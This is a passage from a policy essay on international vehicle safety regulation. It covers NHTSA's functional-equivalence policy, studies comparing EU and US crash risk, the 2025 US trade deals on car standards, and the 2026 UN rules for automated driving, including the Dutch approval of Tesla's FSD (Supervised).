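Counting adoptions can also miss a regulation's effects in countries that haven't adopted it. NHTSA found that most passenger vehicles built on international platforms and sold in the United States already had the head protection described in GTR 9, because so many other countries require it. American pedestrians may therefore benefit from the GTR without an American rule. Some of that protection would presumably exist without the GTR, since European and Japanese rules came first. It also doesn't extend to pickups designed mainly for American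 buyers.

Freund and Oliver compared car trade before and after countries joined the 1958 Agreement. A similar study of the GTRs would be hard to do because missing reports make it uncertain when some countries adopted them. Governments also tend to adopt the rules that suit them, so if roads became safer after adoption, the reason might be that the government already took safety seriously.

The most informative cases are those in which a government adopts a rule it had failed to write by itself. Pedestrian protection in the United States could become one. NHTSA abandoned its own attempts in 1981 and 1991, and the 2024 proposal takes its tests and most of its limits from GTR 9. If the agency finishes the standard, there will be a fairly strong case that the shared research helped. If it drops the proposal, the GTR will still have shaped the cars Americans buy, but mostly through other countries'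 laws.

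## Accepting each other's different rules as equivalent

Both UN agreements start from common rules, which governments can take many years to write and put into national law. Under equivalence, each side instead keeps its own rules and accepts products built to the other's, so a car designed for Germany could be sold unchanged in Ohio.

Under world trade law, members of the World Trade Organization must give "positive consideration" to accepting one another's rules as equivalent, provided they are satisfied that the foreign rules meet their own objectives. A government that isn't satisfied can reject the foreign rule.

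### NHTSA's test for a foreign rule

In April 1996 American and European carmakers asked their governments for a way to agree that two different rules were equivalent. NHTSA published a draft procedure that November, held a workshop on it in January 1997 and issued the final version, *Rulemaking Procedures* (1998), six weeks before the United States signed the 1998 Agreement. The procedure uses the term "functional equivalence" because the agency compares what two rules achieve rather than how they are worded.

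NHTSA asks whether vehicles built to the foreign standard produce at least as many safety benefits as vehicles built to the American one. For rules on protecting people in a crash, this mostly means deaths and injuries prevented. The agency considers records of real crashes the best evidence. If it doesn't have enough of them, it can use compliance test results or further research, but it treats estimates from these sources with more caution. What it does next depends on the result:

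| NHTSA's finding about the foreign standard | What NHTSA does |
|---|---|
| Fewer benefits than the American standard | Ends the rulemaking |
| About the same benefits | Proposes either to let manufacturers choose between the two standards or to align the American standard with the foreign one |
| About the same, if manufacturers also meet one extra American requirement | May propose accepting the foreign standard plus that requirement |
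| More benefits | Proposes raising the American standard to the foreign level if the costs and the law justify it, and otherwise may propose a choice |

Any change still has to go through public comment and meet the usual requirements of American law. When staff time is limited, NHTSA gives petitions to raise an American standard priority over petitions that only seek an alternative. To encourage reciprocity, when an American standard did at least as well as a foreign one, the agency might also send its comparison to the other government and ask it to consider accepting the American standard.

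### The missing crash data

Manufacturers liked the idea of accepting different rules as equivalent but doubted that anyone could supply the evidence. Nissan told NHTSA that in most cases somebody would have to produce the data specially, which most countries would find difficult and expensive, and Suzuki had a similar worry. Chrysler pointed out that it might be impossible to count the lives saved by rules that help drivers avoid crashes, such as those for lights or brakes, and suggested comparing how well the equipment performs instead.

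New cars sold in the United States have to meet American standards, so there is very little American data on cars that meet only European ones. Europe has plenty of such data, but its roads, drivers, seat belt use and mix of large and small cars are different. NHTSA acknowledged that a standard with a good record abroad might not perform as well in the United States.

Manufacturers also build in a safety margin, which can hide the difference between two rules. Suppose one country allows a head injury score of 1,000 for a hood and another allows 1,300, but every car on sale in both countries scores about 700. Crash records will show no difference between the two countries' hoods. The rules are still not equivalent, because the second country would allow a new model that scores 1,250.

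An importers' association suggested treating two standards as equivalent if they took a similar design approach. NHTSA replied that it would need compliance test data to know whether the approaches were the same. But it accepted Chrysler's point for crash avoidance rules, where it might compare measured performance instead of deaths. It also promised not to automatically reject a petition that lacked one kind of data.

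Consumer groups and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, warned that harmonization must not lead to standards at the lowest common denominator. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety added that a single total of lives saved can hide who benefits. For example, if a foreign rule saved 50 more drivers but 50 fewer pedestrians than the American rule, the two would look equivalent.

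The group also wanted to require NHTSA to raise an American standard whenever a foreign one performed better. NHTSA did not go that far, and it didn't fully resolve the problem of totals either. It can accept a foreign standard plus an extra requirement, but this helps only if the agency notices what the foreign standard lacks.

### What became of the petitions

By May 1998 the American Automobile Manufacturers Association had asked NHTSA to accept European rules on windshield defrosting, wipers, headlamp covers, head restraints and seat belts as alternatives to the American ones. NHTSA replied that the association had not supplied enough data and analysis. Under its new policy, the agency would deny any such petition that lacked an analysis of the relative benefits. Carmakers therefore had to supply evidence they had just described as hard to find.

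In a sixth, more ambitious petition, two carmakers' associations and IIHS asked NHTSA to let manufacturers meet either the American or the European side-impact standard for seven years, after which the European one would become compulsory. The insurers' involvement suggests that this was more than an attempt to cut costs.

NHTSA never made that switch. In 2007 it strengthened its own side-impact standard by adding a pole crash test. Governments later dealt with head restraints through a GTR. The petition evidently did not remove the difference for seat belts, since the Congressional Research Service still cited them in 2014 as an example of a simple part with different American and European standards.

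The policy therefore set a reasonable test that few petitioners could pass. This protected American safety levels, NHTSA's main aim, but meant that equivalence did little for trade.

### The transatlantic talks

In July 2013 the United States and the EU began negotiating the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), a trade agreement that would also reduce regulatory differences. American and European carmakers asked for much more than they had in the 1990s. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they wanted each side to treat a vehicle that met either side's safety or environmental regulations as offering the same protection. Their plan would have accepted both sets of rules at once, whereas NHTSA's policy compares one standard at a time and requires the petitioner to supply an analysis.

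The carmakers estimated that regulatory and other non-tariff barriers had the same effect as a 26 percent tariff on vehicles, the Congressional Research Service reported. They projected that removing tariffs and just a tenth of the other barriers could raise American vehicle and parts exports to the EU by more than 200 percent and European exports to the United States by 71 percent. Freund and Oliver's estimate from the 1958 Agreement is much smaller, a rise of just over 20 percent in car trade, but it excludes the effect of removing tariffs.

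A better argument for accepting each other's rules is that some safety rules are incompatible. If two countries set different emissions limits, a manufacturer can often build one car that meets the stricter limit and sell it in both. Safety rules often can't be ranked this way, as Freund and Oliver explain. American and European crash tests use different speeds and barriers, and the American tests also have to account for passengers who aren't wearing seat belts. For front lights, no single color satisfied both sets of rules. Since a manufacturer can't resolve these differences by building a better car, accepting either rule would save the most money here, but these rules are also the hardest to compare.

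GlobalAutoRegs argued that mutual recognition would remain difficult even if the two sides in the negotiations had identical rules, because they check compliance differently. The German authority may accept American rules as good enough but still want an official to confirm that an American car meets them. NHTSA, for its part, had noted in 1998 that it might need to modify a foreign standard's test procedures to make them objective enough for American law.

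The talks stopped at the end of 2016 without an agreement, so neither side had to solve these problems. Before then, researchers had tried to find out whether cars built to the two sets of rules were equally safe.

### Comparing road deaths

Freund and Oliver compared road deaths in EU countries and American states. They found 15.8 deaths per 100,000 vehicles in the EU and 13.6 in the United States, and tested whether the difference could be due to chance. Their equation can be written as:

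deaths per 100,000 vehicles in place *i* = constant + β × (1 if *i* is in the EU, 0 if it is an American state) + γ × log of GDP per person + error

β should be positive if cars built to European rules are more dangerous and negative if they are safer. It was not statistically different from zero, with or without the income term, and it was also very small once Freund and Oliver included income. Income mattered much more. Places with 10 percent higher GDP per person had two to three fewer deaths per 100,000 vehicles, so an income difference of that size could account for the whole gap in death rates between the EU and the United States. They concluded that the quality of roads, the age of cars, the weather and law enforcement matter far more than vehicle rules.

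That conclusion is plausible, but it makes the comparison a weak test of the rules. If other causes dominate the death rate, they could hide a fairly large difference between two rules. The effect of a single rule can also be small. NHTSA expects its proposed pedestrian standard to prevent about 67 deaths a year, or about 0.03 per 100,000 vehicles, given the roughly 250 million vehicles on American roads. A comparison of 28 EU countries with 50 states could not detect a change that small in a rate of 13.6.

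The result also depends on the measure. American road deaths were considerably higher than European ones when measured per person instead of per vehicle, partly because Americans own more vehicles and drive more. Both measures include the effects of old vehicles and bad roads, so neither isolates the effect of the cars themselves.

Failing to find a difference is also weaker evidence than showing equivalence. To show equivalence, researchers would first have to choose the largest difference they could tolerate, say half a death per 100,000 vehicles, and then show that the true difference is very probably smaller. Freund and Oliver tested only whether the difference was zero.

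### Comparing injuries in similar crashes

In 2015, Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, with Swedish and other European partners, published a second study, *Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and US Vehicles*, with funding from the car industry. It used detailed investigations of individual crashes, which record how severe the crash was and what injuries doctors found.

Researchers built one statistical model of the risk of serious injury or death for people in cars built to EU rules and another for people in cars built to American rules, then applied both models to the same set of crashes. This is more useful than comparing death rates because it estimates how the same people would have fared in similar crashes in the other kind of car.

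| Crashes | Risk in cars built to EU rules | Risk in cars built to US rules |
|---|---|---|
| American front and side crashes | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| European front and side crashes | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| American rollovers | 12.8% | 7.1% |
| European rollovers | 10.3% | 6.7% |

The European cars probably protected people better in front and side crashes, and the American cars probably did better in rollovers. Flannagan and her colleagues stressed that the estimates were uncertain, but the result still raised doubts about a plan that treated the two sets of cars as equally protective.

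Whether European or American cars are safer overall depends on how often cars roll over. Based on the American figures in the table, European cars are safer when rollovers make up less than about 17 percent of the crashes, and American cars are safer above that share. So a regulator in a country with many tall pickups might reasonably reach a different conclusion from one in a country of small hatchbacks, even if both trusted the same study.

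### Why neither study settles a single rule

NHTSA's policy requires comparing one rule with its counterpart, for example the American seat belt standard with the European one. Freund and Oliver compared whole countries and states, and Flannagan's team compared whole cars, so neither study can provide this. A European car might do better in side crashes because of the side-impact rule, because European consumer ratings reward stronger doors, or because manufacturers exceed the legal minimum by different amounts.

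Neither study measures all the effects of vehicle rules. Flannagan's team estimated the risk to people inside cars that had already crashed, so its estimates leave out how badly a car injures a pedestrian it hits. In separate analyses, the team found that American headlamps made pedestrians more conspicuous and that European driver-side mirrors reduced the risk in lane-change crashes, but these are only two of the many features that help drivers avoid crashes. Freund and Oliver's figures reflect avoided crashes, but only as a small part of a total that depends largely on income and roads.

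Accepting rules one at a time can produce a less safe car than accepting whole rulebooks. If the differences in the table came entirely from two rules, one on side impacts and one on rollovers, a manufacturer that could choose separately might meet the American side-impact rule and the European rollover rule. Its cars would then have the weaker protection in both kinds of crash. The carmakers' TTIP proposal covered vehicles that met one side's regulations or the other's, so it would have avoided this problem if regulators had required manufacturers to stick to one rulebook. But it would also have required each government to accept every weakness in the other's rules.

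### What the United States agreed with its trading partners in 2025

Equivalence came up again in 2025 in negotiations over tariffs. Within a few weeks that summer, the United States announced deals with Japan, South Korea and the EU that all covered cars built to American standards.

| | What the official texts promise | Whose cars benefit | State of progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | To accept passenger cars built and safety-certified in the United States without additional testing | American-built cars only | New certification system since February 2026 |
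| South Korea | To remove the limit of 50,000 American-standard cars a year per manufacturer | American-built cars only | Korea announced the removal in July 2025, but a later American text still put it in the future |
| European Union | Both sides intend to recognize each other's car standards | Cars from both sides | Tariff terms in force, but apparently no agreement on recognition |

### Japan drops the tests and keeps the decision

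Japan moved fastest. In September 2025 the Federal Register (2025) published a presidential order that described Japan as "working to accept" American-built and American-certified passenger cars without more tests. On February 16, 2026, Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) created a system for doing so, which it announced in the press release *米国製乗用車の認定制度を創設します* (2026).

Before an American certificate can get a car onto the Japanese market, the minister must certify that the car poses no obstacle to safety or pollution control, taking into account any measures the importer has taken. The car then counts as meeting whichever Japanese requirements the minister lists for it. Under the revised safety regulations, MLIT's *道路運送車両の保安基準* (2026), the minister can attach conditions, a time limit or restrictions on use to the certification, and can withdraw it if the car causes or might cause a hazard.

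The importer must be the manufacturer or another company able to fix faults, according to an accompanying MLIT notice (2026). The ministry must publish each certification and the reasons for any withdrawal. Certified cars carry a mark on the back, and their inspection certificates record that they entered through this system.

Japan has removed tests for exhaust emissions and noise, Jiji Press reported in *Japan Simplifies Import Procedures for U.S.-Made Vehicles* (2026). Officials assess the American compliance documents instead, according to Vimal's *Japan to streamline safety approval for US-built vehicles* (2026). Japan thus relies on the American rules and on the manufacturer's statement that a car meets them, but a Japanese minister still decides on each car, unlike under the 1958 Agreement.

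The minister's power to set conditions could matter a good deal, because people in Japan drive on the left and American headlamps suit driving on the right. A foreign rule can be as protective at home as Japan's rule is in Japan and still be unsuitable for Japanese roads.

The arrangement does not oblige the United States to accept cars built to Japanese rules, so a Toyota made for Japan must still meet the FMVSS before it can be sold in the United States. Even so, Japanese companies were among the first to plan to use the system. Toyota intends to import three models to Japan from its American factories. Honda (2026) announced that it would sell two American-built models in Japan from the second half of 2026, the Acura Integra Type S and the Honda Passport TrailSport Elite. Both companies already knew the Japanese market and could easily provide repairs there.

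### South Korea lifts a limit that few reached

South Korea had for years accepted cars built to American safety standards under its free trade agreement with the United States, but only up to a yearly limit for each manufacturer. In 2018 the two governments doubled that limit from 25,000 cars to 50,000. General Motors and Ford had each shipped fewer than 10,000 cars to Korea the year before, as Gardner Business Media reported, so the old limit had not restrained either of them.

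On July 31, 2025, Korea's presidential office announced that it had abolished the limit and expected little effect on the domestic market, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*. In a later fact sheet, *The United States and Korea Agree to the Korea Strategic Trade*, the Office of the United States Trade Representative wrote that Korea "will eliminate" the limit. Korea had evidently made the political decision in July but still had to change the rule, and it is unclear whether it has done so since.

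Industry officials and other experts who spoke to The Korea Times (2025) expected no major rebound in sales for most American brands, because Korean buyers prefer well-balanced, convenient cars at reasonable prices. If they are right, the barrier that equivalence removed affected sales less than the cars' features and prices did.

Korea's arrangement is simpler to run than a European one would be because Korea, like the United States, uses self-certification, so its regulator doesn't need a substitute for the government approval that American cars lack. As in Japan, recognition goes only one way, and Korean cars must still meet American standards to be sold in the United States.

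### The US–EU statement of intent

The EU's promise is broader but vaguer. In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework on an agreement*, published on August 21, 2025, the two sides wrote that they "intend to accept and provide mutual recognition to each other's standards" for cars. Each side would accept the other's rules even though they differ, whereas mutual recognition under the 1958 Agreement means accepting approvals granted under a common rule.

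For cars, the two sides only "intend" to act, while elsewhere in the same paragraph they "commit" to work together on reducing non-tariff barriers. The German Marshall Fund, a policy research organization, notes that the framework is not legally binding. The European Commission's public summary described this part of the deal as "working together on car standards", which is weaker still. The statement does not compare the two rulebooks or set a date for accepting them.

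To carry out the American side of the trade statement, NHTSA would presumably have to amend its standards through the usual rulemaking, because the statement itself cannot change them. If NHTSA followed its 1998 policy, it would have to compare the benefits of European and American rules, an analysis that earlier petitioners failed to supply.

The United States agreed to lower its tariff on European cars to a combined rate of 15 percent once the EU formally proposed cutting its own tariffs on American industrial goods. Europe could therefore get the lower rate without recognizing any American car standard. European manufacturers cared most about the tariff, judging by the response of VDA (2025), which called the tariff provisions particularly important but noted that 15 percent was still far above the original 2.5 percent.

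The EU has since carried out its side of the tariff deal. The European Parliament gave final approval to two laws on it on June 16, 2026 (European Parliament, *EU-US trade*, 2026). Mutual recognition has moved much more slowly. Early in 2026, the two sides had not yet agreed on it, and a Commission spokesperson told WardsAuto that the EU would change its approval rules "once" they had.

In August 2026 the American ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, called on the EU to keep its promises on non-tariff barriers, singling out two laws on companies' social and environmental responsibilities. The Commission replied that talks were continuing but that its regulatory framework was not negotiable (Tessier, 2026, *Washington accentue la pression sur les règles de l'UE*). As of December 2026, the two sides do not appear to have agreed on recognizing car standards.

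### The argument over American cars in Europe

In July 2025, before the joint statement came out, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a research and campaign group in Brussels, and eight other organizations urged the EU not to repeat the Japanese deal (ETSC, *EU–US trade agreement moves forward as safety groups urge vigilance*, 2025). When the statement appeared, ETSC's director, Antonio Avenoso, accused the EU of having "waved the white flag on road safety" (ETSC, *Mutual recognition deal with U.S. will cost lives on Europe's roads*, 2025).

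The cities of Paris, Brussels and Amsterdam and more than 75 civil society groups argued in a letter to European lawmakers (ETSC, 2025) that American vehicles are heavier and more dangerous to people outside them. They said American rules neither require fronts that give way when they hit a pedestrian nor forbid sharp edges. They also expected more pollution, because the EU is starting to limit particles from brakes and tires while the United States is weakening its air pollution rules.

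The most useful evidence on their side is a list. ETSC's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* compares the rules one by one and covers 13 systems or measures for cars and vans that the EU regulates and the United States does not, or not yet. Some examples are:

- Emergency lane keeping, which steers a drifting car back, has been compulsory on new cars in the EU since July 2024.
- Intelligent speed assistance, which helps drivers keep to the speed limit, became compulsory on the same date.
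- Pedestrian protection for the head and legs has been part of EU approval since 2005, while NHTSA has only proposed a rule for the head.
- Rear seat belt reminders have been compulsory in the EU since 2021, and the American rule takes effect in September 2027.

Equivalence is much easier to judge when one side has no rule at all than when the two sides have different seat belt tests. A car without emergency lane keeping cannot match the benefits of a car that has it, however good its other equipment. Under NHTSA's 1998 equivalence test, having no rule would probably not count as equivalent to having one, at least when rules are compared one at a time.

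But the list is one-sided by design. ETSC left out measures that both sides require in incompatible forms, and it did not look for requirements that exist only in the United States, such as crash protection for passengers not wearing seat belts. The list includes automatic emergency braking, even though ETSC acknowledges that the American standard, due in September 2029 unless a court case stops it, is stricter than the EU's.

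The letter's signatories also credited EU vehicle rules with helping to cut European road deaths by 36 percent, according to Transport & Environment's *Accepting US car standards would risk European lives*. Better roads, enforcement and medical care presumably contributed too, so the decline does not show how many people would die if the EU accepted American rules.

The practical dispute so far has been over pickups. Manufacturers and importers can already bring small numbers of American vehicles, such as the Ram 1500 and Ford F-150, into the EU through Individual Vehicle Approval, in which a national authority checks each vehicle against national requirements instead of the full EU rules. When the Commission drafted changes to these rules, the American Automotive Policy Council, which represents General Motors, Ford and Stellantis, complained that the draft left out American safety standards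 and California's emissions standards. In a letter of December 16, 2025, which WardsAuto saw, the council wrote that the draft contradicted the joint statement and would reduce the access American vehicles already had.

The Commission denied any contradiction, since the two sides had not yet agreed on recognition. Citing the Financial Times, *EU rules on pick-up trucks draw US automaker pushback* (Vimal, 2026) reports that Puzder also warned in an interview that tighter rules could put the trade deal at risk.

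Lucien Mathieu of Transport & Environment, a European campaign group, answered that American manufacturers could keep selling pickups in Europe if the trucks met the EU's pedestrian protection standards and its other rules for mass-market vehicles. He pointed out that Toyota's Hilux and Ford's Ranger already meet them. This weakens the claim that European rules exclude pickups in general, although both models are smaller than the trucks in dispute.

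NHTSA's 1998 policy allows a possible compromise in which a regulator accepts a foreign standard if products also meet a specified extra requirement. The EU could, for example, accept American crash protection rules but still require every imported pickup to pass the pedestrian tests and have emergency lane keeping. That would spare manufacturers some repeat crash tests, but they would still have to redesign the front of their largest trucks, which is probably the expense they most want to avoid.

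## Automated driving: rules adopted in 2026

On June 24, 2026, WP.29 adopted the first global rules for vehicles that drive themselves. Governments tried to agree on common rules while few of them had national ones. Disputes over whether two countries' rules are equivalent start after each country has written its own.

### The same requirements under two agreements

WP.29 adopted two rules on the same day, UN Regulation No. 185 under the 1958 Agreement and GTR 26 under the 1998 Agreement. Canada's delegate praised the idea of putting the same technical requirements into both, according to the session report excerpted by GlobalAutoRegs. WP.29 also adopted 92 amendments to older UN Regulations, many of which were written for cars with a driver, a steering wheel and pedals.

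| | UN Regulation No. 185 | GTR 26 |
|---|---|---|
| When it takes effect | About January 30, 2027, unless 13 or more parties object | In each country, on the date that country sets after adopting it |
| Who judges the manufacturer's evidence | The approval authority | Whoever national law appoints |
| What a favorable judgment means abroad | Other countries that apply the regulation must accept the approval | Nothing, unless another country chooses to rely on it |

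The date Regulation No. 185 takes effect is based on a notice that the United Nations (2026) sent on July 30, which gave the parties six months to object. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* gave an expected date about a month after the vote, but the six-month objection period makes that too early.

### What the United States and China did next

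Twelve parties voted for GTR 26, including the United States and China, which had co-chaired the group that drafted it. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. The session report does not list India, so India presumably did not vote and has no duty to consider adopting the regulation.

Because the United States voted for the GTR, it now has to consider adopting it. On July 31, five weeks after the vote, NHTSA opened a public docket on its voluntary guidance for automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance may include chapters on safety management systems and safety cases, which are also the core of the GTR. Comments are open until July 31, 2027. As of early December 2026, however, NHTSA does not appear to have proposed a binding standard based on the GTR.

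American law makes it hard to write a binding version of the GTR. The Safety Act requires standards to be stated in objective terms, but the draft GTR set no objective, quantitative performance requirements, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). For example, it required that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", which no laboratory can test with repeatable results. Before the vote, Sidley predicted that the United States "almost certainly" would not write the text into its regulations. If that is right, the United States voted for a GTR that it cannot easily adopt, although companies that follow the new guidance may end up preparing much the same evidence.

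Two days after the vote, China's industry ministry announced that mandatory national standards would build on the GTR and add more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). A Level 3 system drives the car under certain conditions but can ask the person at the wheel to take over, while a Level 4 system can bring the car to safety without help. 王 (2026) reported in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* that drafting was already complete and the standard was going through approval.

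The Chinese standard also includes standardized test scenarios, whereas the GTR prescribes no fixed tests. A foreign company with a complete file for the GTR may therefore still have to run the Chinese scenarios. The 1998 Agreement allows China to set stricter national rules, but each addition reduces what manufacturers save by having a common text.

### What a manufacturer has to show

The hatchback's maker might add a system that drives the car on motorways in dry weather at up to 110 km/h. The person at the wheel could read but would have to take over when asked. Regulation No. 185 and GTR 26 would both cover this system because it does all the driving within stated limits. Neither covers a system that needs the driver to watch the road throughout.

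The company first describes the conditions in which the system may drive, known as its operational design domain. These include the geographic area, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. For the hatchback, the domain would exclude city streets and heavy rain.

The company also needs a safety management system, a set of processes for finding and reducing risks. The system must cover the product's whole life, from design through production to use on the road, and internal and external auditors must check it periodically. Draft guidance emphasizes the company's safety principles, its lines of responsibility and how it involves its staff. These audits can miss a lot. For example, a July 2026 proposal would have changed the guidance to focus on whether training plans exist and are kept up to date, instead of expecting a company to actively develop its staff's competence,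 so a company with good plans but poor training might pass.

The company then tests the system in simulation, on a track and on public roads. Road tests alone would take too long. If careful human drivers had one fatal crash every 100 million kilometers, the company would have to drive about 300 million kilometers without one to be 95 percent confident that its system was at least as safe. At the human rate, the chance of driving that far without a fatal crash is e⁻³, or about 5 percent. Simulation can cover rare events much faster, but its results depend on the quality of the simulator, so the company must show that its simulator is credible. The authorities can also ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

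The company brings all this together in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, made up of claims, supporting arguments and evidence. One claim for the hatchback might be that it will not hit a car broken down in its lane. The argument might be that the sensors detect a stationary car 150 meters ahead, while the hatchback needs about 95 meters to stop from 110 km/h. The evidence could be detection distances measured on a track, braking tests and several thousand simulated breakdowns, some just beyond a bend.

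In the safety case, the company must also show that any remaining risk, such as from a dirty sensor or sudden fog, is not unreasonable. Overall, the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

Each car must store safety-related data about how the system drove. Investigators must be able to read the data through an electronic interface, in a standard format, and the company must supply the information needed to interpret it.

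After the car goes on sale, the company has to monitor how the system performs, investigate incidents and report those relevant to safety. Crashes are rare, so the experts are also looking for earlier warning signs. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission presented research that tested several indicators on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best indicator, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 percent of the time. An authority could use such indicators to notice, before anyone is hurt, that a new software version follows other cars too closely.

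### Accepting a judgment instead of a measurement

Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March 2026 that the automated driving rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The preamble to the EU's own rule for fully automated vehicles, on EUR-Lex, explains that regulators need the manufacturer's documentation as well as performance tests because these systems are so complex. A Swiss laboratory that doubts a Dutch headlamp approval can measure the lamp again, but it can't check a safety case in the same way.

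A Dutch approval under Regulation No. 185 will therefore record the authority's opinion of an argument and of the organization that made it. Two competent authorities could read the same file and disagree without either making a measurable mistake. The Swiss authority would have to repeat much of the Dutch assessment to check the approval properly.

In January 2026, the Swiss delegate asked whether the draft's requirements on the competence of approval authorities also applied to authorities that only receive approvals granted elsewhere. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the British delegate answered that they applied only to the authority granting the approval. This helps small countries, which can admit automated cars without hiring their own specialists, but many of the countries relying on an approval may be unable to tell whether it was justified.

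Several parts of the rules leave room for different judgments:

- Draft guidance asks manufacturers to explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do, taking national differences into account. A careful driver on a flat Dutch motorway may behave differently from one on a Swiss mountain road.
- In September the UK listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions that match no requirement.
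- In May an expert from the advocacy group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. Some of the other experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question.

Faults are also harder to prove. A headlamp that fails a measurement gives the Swiss authority clear grounds to notify the Dutch one, but a crash does not, because the rules accept that some risk will remain. The Swiss authority would have to show that crashes are more frequent or more serious than the safety case predicted, and the manufacturer would collect and hold most of the data on that.

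Importing countries still control how people use the cars. The duty to recognize an approval covers the vehicle's technical requirements, while national law determines whether the person at the wheel may read and who is responsible after a crash. In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds its own authorization, licensing and in-use rules (Gardner 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). The carmakers' federation OICA told WP.29 in March that governments still needed to harmonize rules on using the technology.

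### Software that changes after approval

A manufacturer can change a car's driving behavior after it leaves the factory by sending new software. UN Regulation No. 156 already covers these updates. A manufacturer must have an audited process for managing updates, keep track of the software versions its approvals cover, and determine before each release whether the update could affect an approved function. If it could, the manufacturer must go back to the authority that granted the approval.

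This process depends on the company knowing what an update will affect. That is harder with an end-to-end system, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions. Retraining the model to handle roadworks better could also change how it behaves at junctions. In October 2026 Japan told the drafting group that regulators have little insight into how such models reach decisions, and that it can be difficult to reproduce their behavior or find the cause of an accident. Japan proposed working out the issues before deciding whether to amend the rules. The group's list for its next phase of work also includes how large a change must be to need new approval.

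The same month, the Netherlands proposed that authorities instead regulate a company's AI management, meaning its processes for handling data, developing and checking models, controlling changes and monitoring the results. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid AI tests for specific products and the re-approval of model updates. That would be practical, since an authority could hardly repeat a long assessment every few weeks. But a Swiss authority that recognized the original Dutch approval would then be relying on updated software that neither authority had examined, because the Dutch authority would have examined only the company's process for changing it.

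### Keeping the authorities in step

WP.29 has several tools for keeping national judgments consistent, most of them unfinished. The most developed is a guidance document that explains the terms in both rules and what evidence would meet each requirement. In July experts dealt with nearly 60 requests to change it. WP.29 is due to consider adopting it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Regulation No. 185 should take effect about two months earlier, so an authority could start work on its first approvals with only draft guidance.

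A workshop on implementing the rules first met on October 15, 2026, chaired by Canada, France and Japan. It is open to every WP.29 participant, so governments that use type approval can discuss the rules with those that use self-certification. The workshop can recommend interpretations and propose amendments but cannot overrule an authority. The 14-day consultation on significant interpretations under the 1958 Agreement still applies, but it hardly gives other authorities enough time to assess a safety case.

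Another open question is whether authorities should accept one another's audits. Suppose the Dutch authority has audited a company's safety management, and the company wants German approval for a different model. Repeating the audit in Germany would make the company pay twice, and the two authorities may reach different conclusions. But if Germany relies on the Dutch audit, one poor audit could support approvals in several countries. Recognition of these audits is on the work list for the next phase, which runs until 2029.

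Governments are already arguing over a similar problem with cyber security. One proposal would require the same authority to certify a manufacturer's management system and approve the vehicle. Carmakers' and suppliers' associations objected in September that companies would need two or three certificates for the same system. They want authorities to be able to agree to use one another's certificates, but acknowledged that nobody has settled what happens to the other certificates if one is challenged.

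Revision 3 of the 1958 Agreement allows virtual tests if the manufacturer validates its model against physical tests. That comparison is fairly simple for a part that bends under a known force, but a few track tests can't confirm thousands of simulated traffic situations for a driving system, so Regulation No. 185 requires a wider assessment of the simulator's credibility. The UK and the European Commission have proposed using that regulation's approach as a model for virtual tests in other UN Regulations. A workshop on their proposal left open how to qualify authorities and technical services for this work and how large the safety margins should be, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

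### The Dutch approval of Tesla's driving software

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, so the best available test is the approval of a less automated system. On April 10, 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver assistance system that steers, brakes and changes lanes in cities and on motorways. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel but must keep supervising. Its approval raises many of the same difficulties as approving a more automated system, because RDW had to judge complex software that Tesla updates after approval.

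Electrek (2026) reported that the approval falls under UN Regulation No. 171, on driver assistance. Every country applying that regulation would have had to accept an ordinary approval under it. But some of the system's functions went beyond what the regulation allowed, so Tesla also needed an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's 2018 type-approval regulation, which covers new technology that conflicts with existing rules. Ford had used the same article for its hands-free motorway system, according to RDW.

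Article 39 works much like the exemption procedure in the 1958 Agreement, so other member states could choose whether to accept the Dutch approval. The European Commission can extend the approval to the whole EU after a committee vote, which needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 percent of the population.

Nearly a month later, no other EU country had accepted the approval, and the Czech transport ministry had published a detailed explanation of why, according to EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Supervised in Europe*. In June, Finland's transport agency was still examining the approval after talks with Tesla and RDW (Traficom, 2026). By October, eight EU countries allowed the system according to Lambert's *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (2026), or seven according to Auto Bild's *Bekommt Teslas FSD (überwacht) die EU-Zustimmung?*.

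The European Transport Safety Council, which had opposed accepting American car standards, asked RDW whether it had tested the system in other EU countries and how it knew that the system would be equally safe on their roads (ETSC's *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*). These are reasonable questions for any country considering accepting the approval, since lane markings, signs and cyclists' habits differ a good deal across Europe and affect such a system much more than they affect a seat belt.

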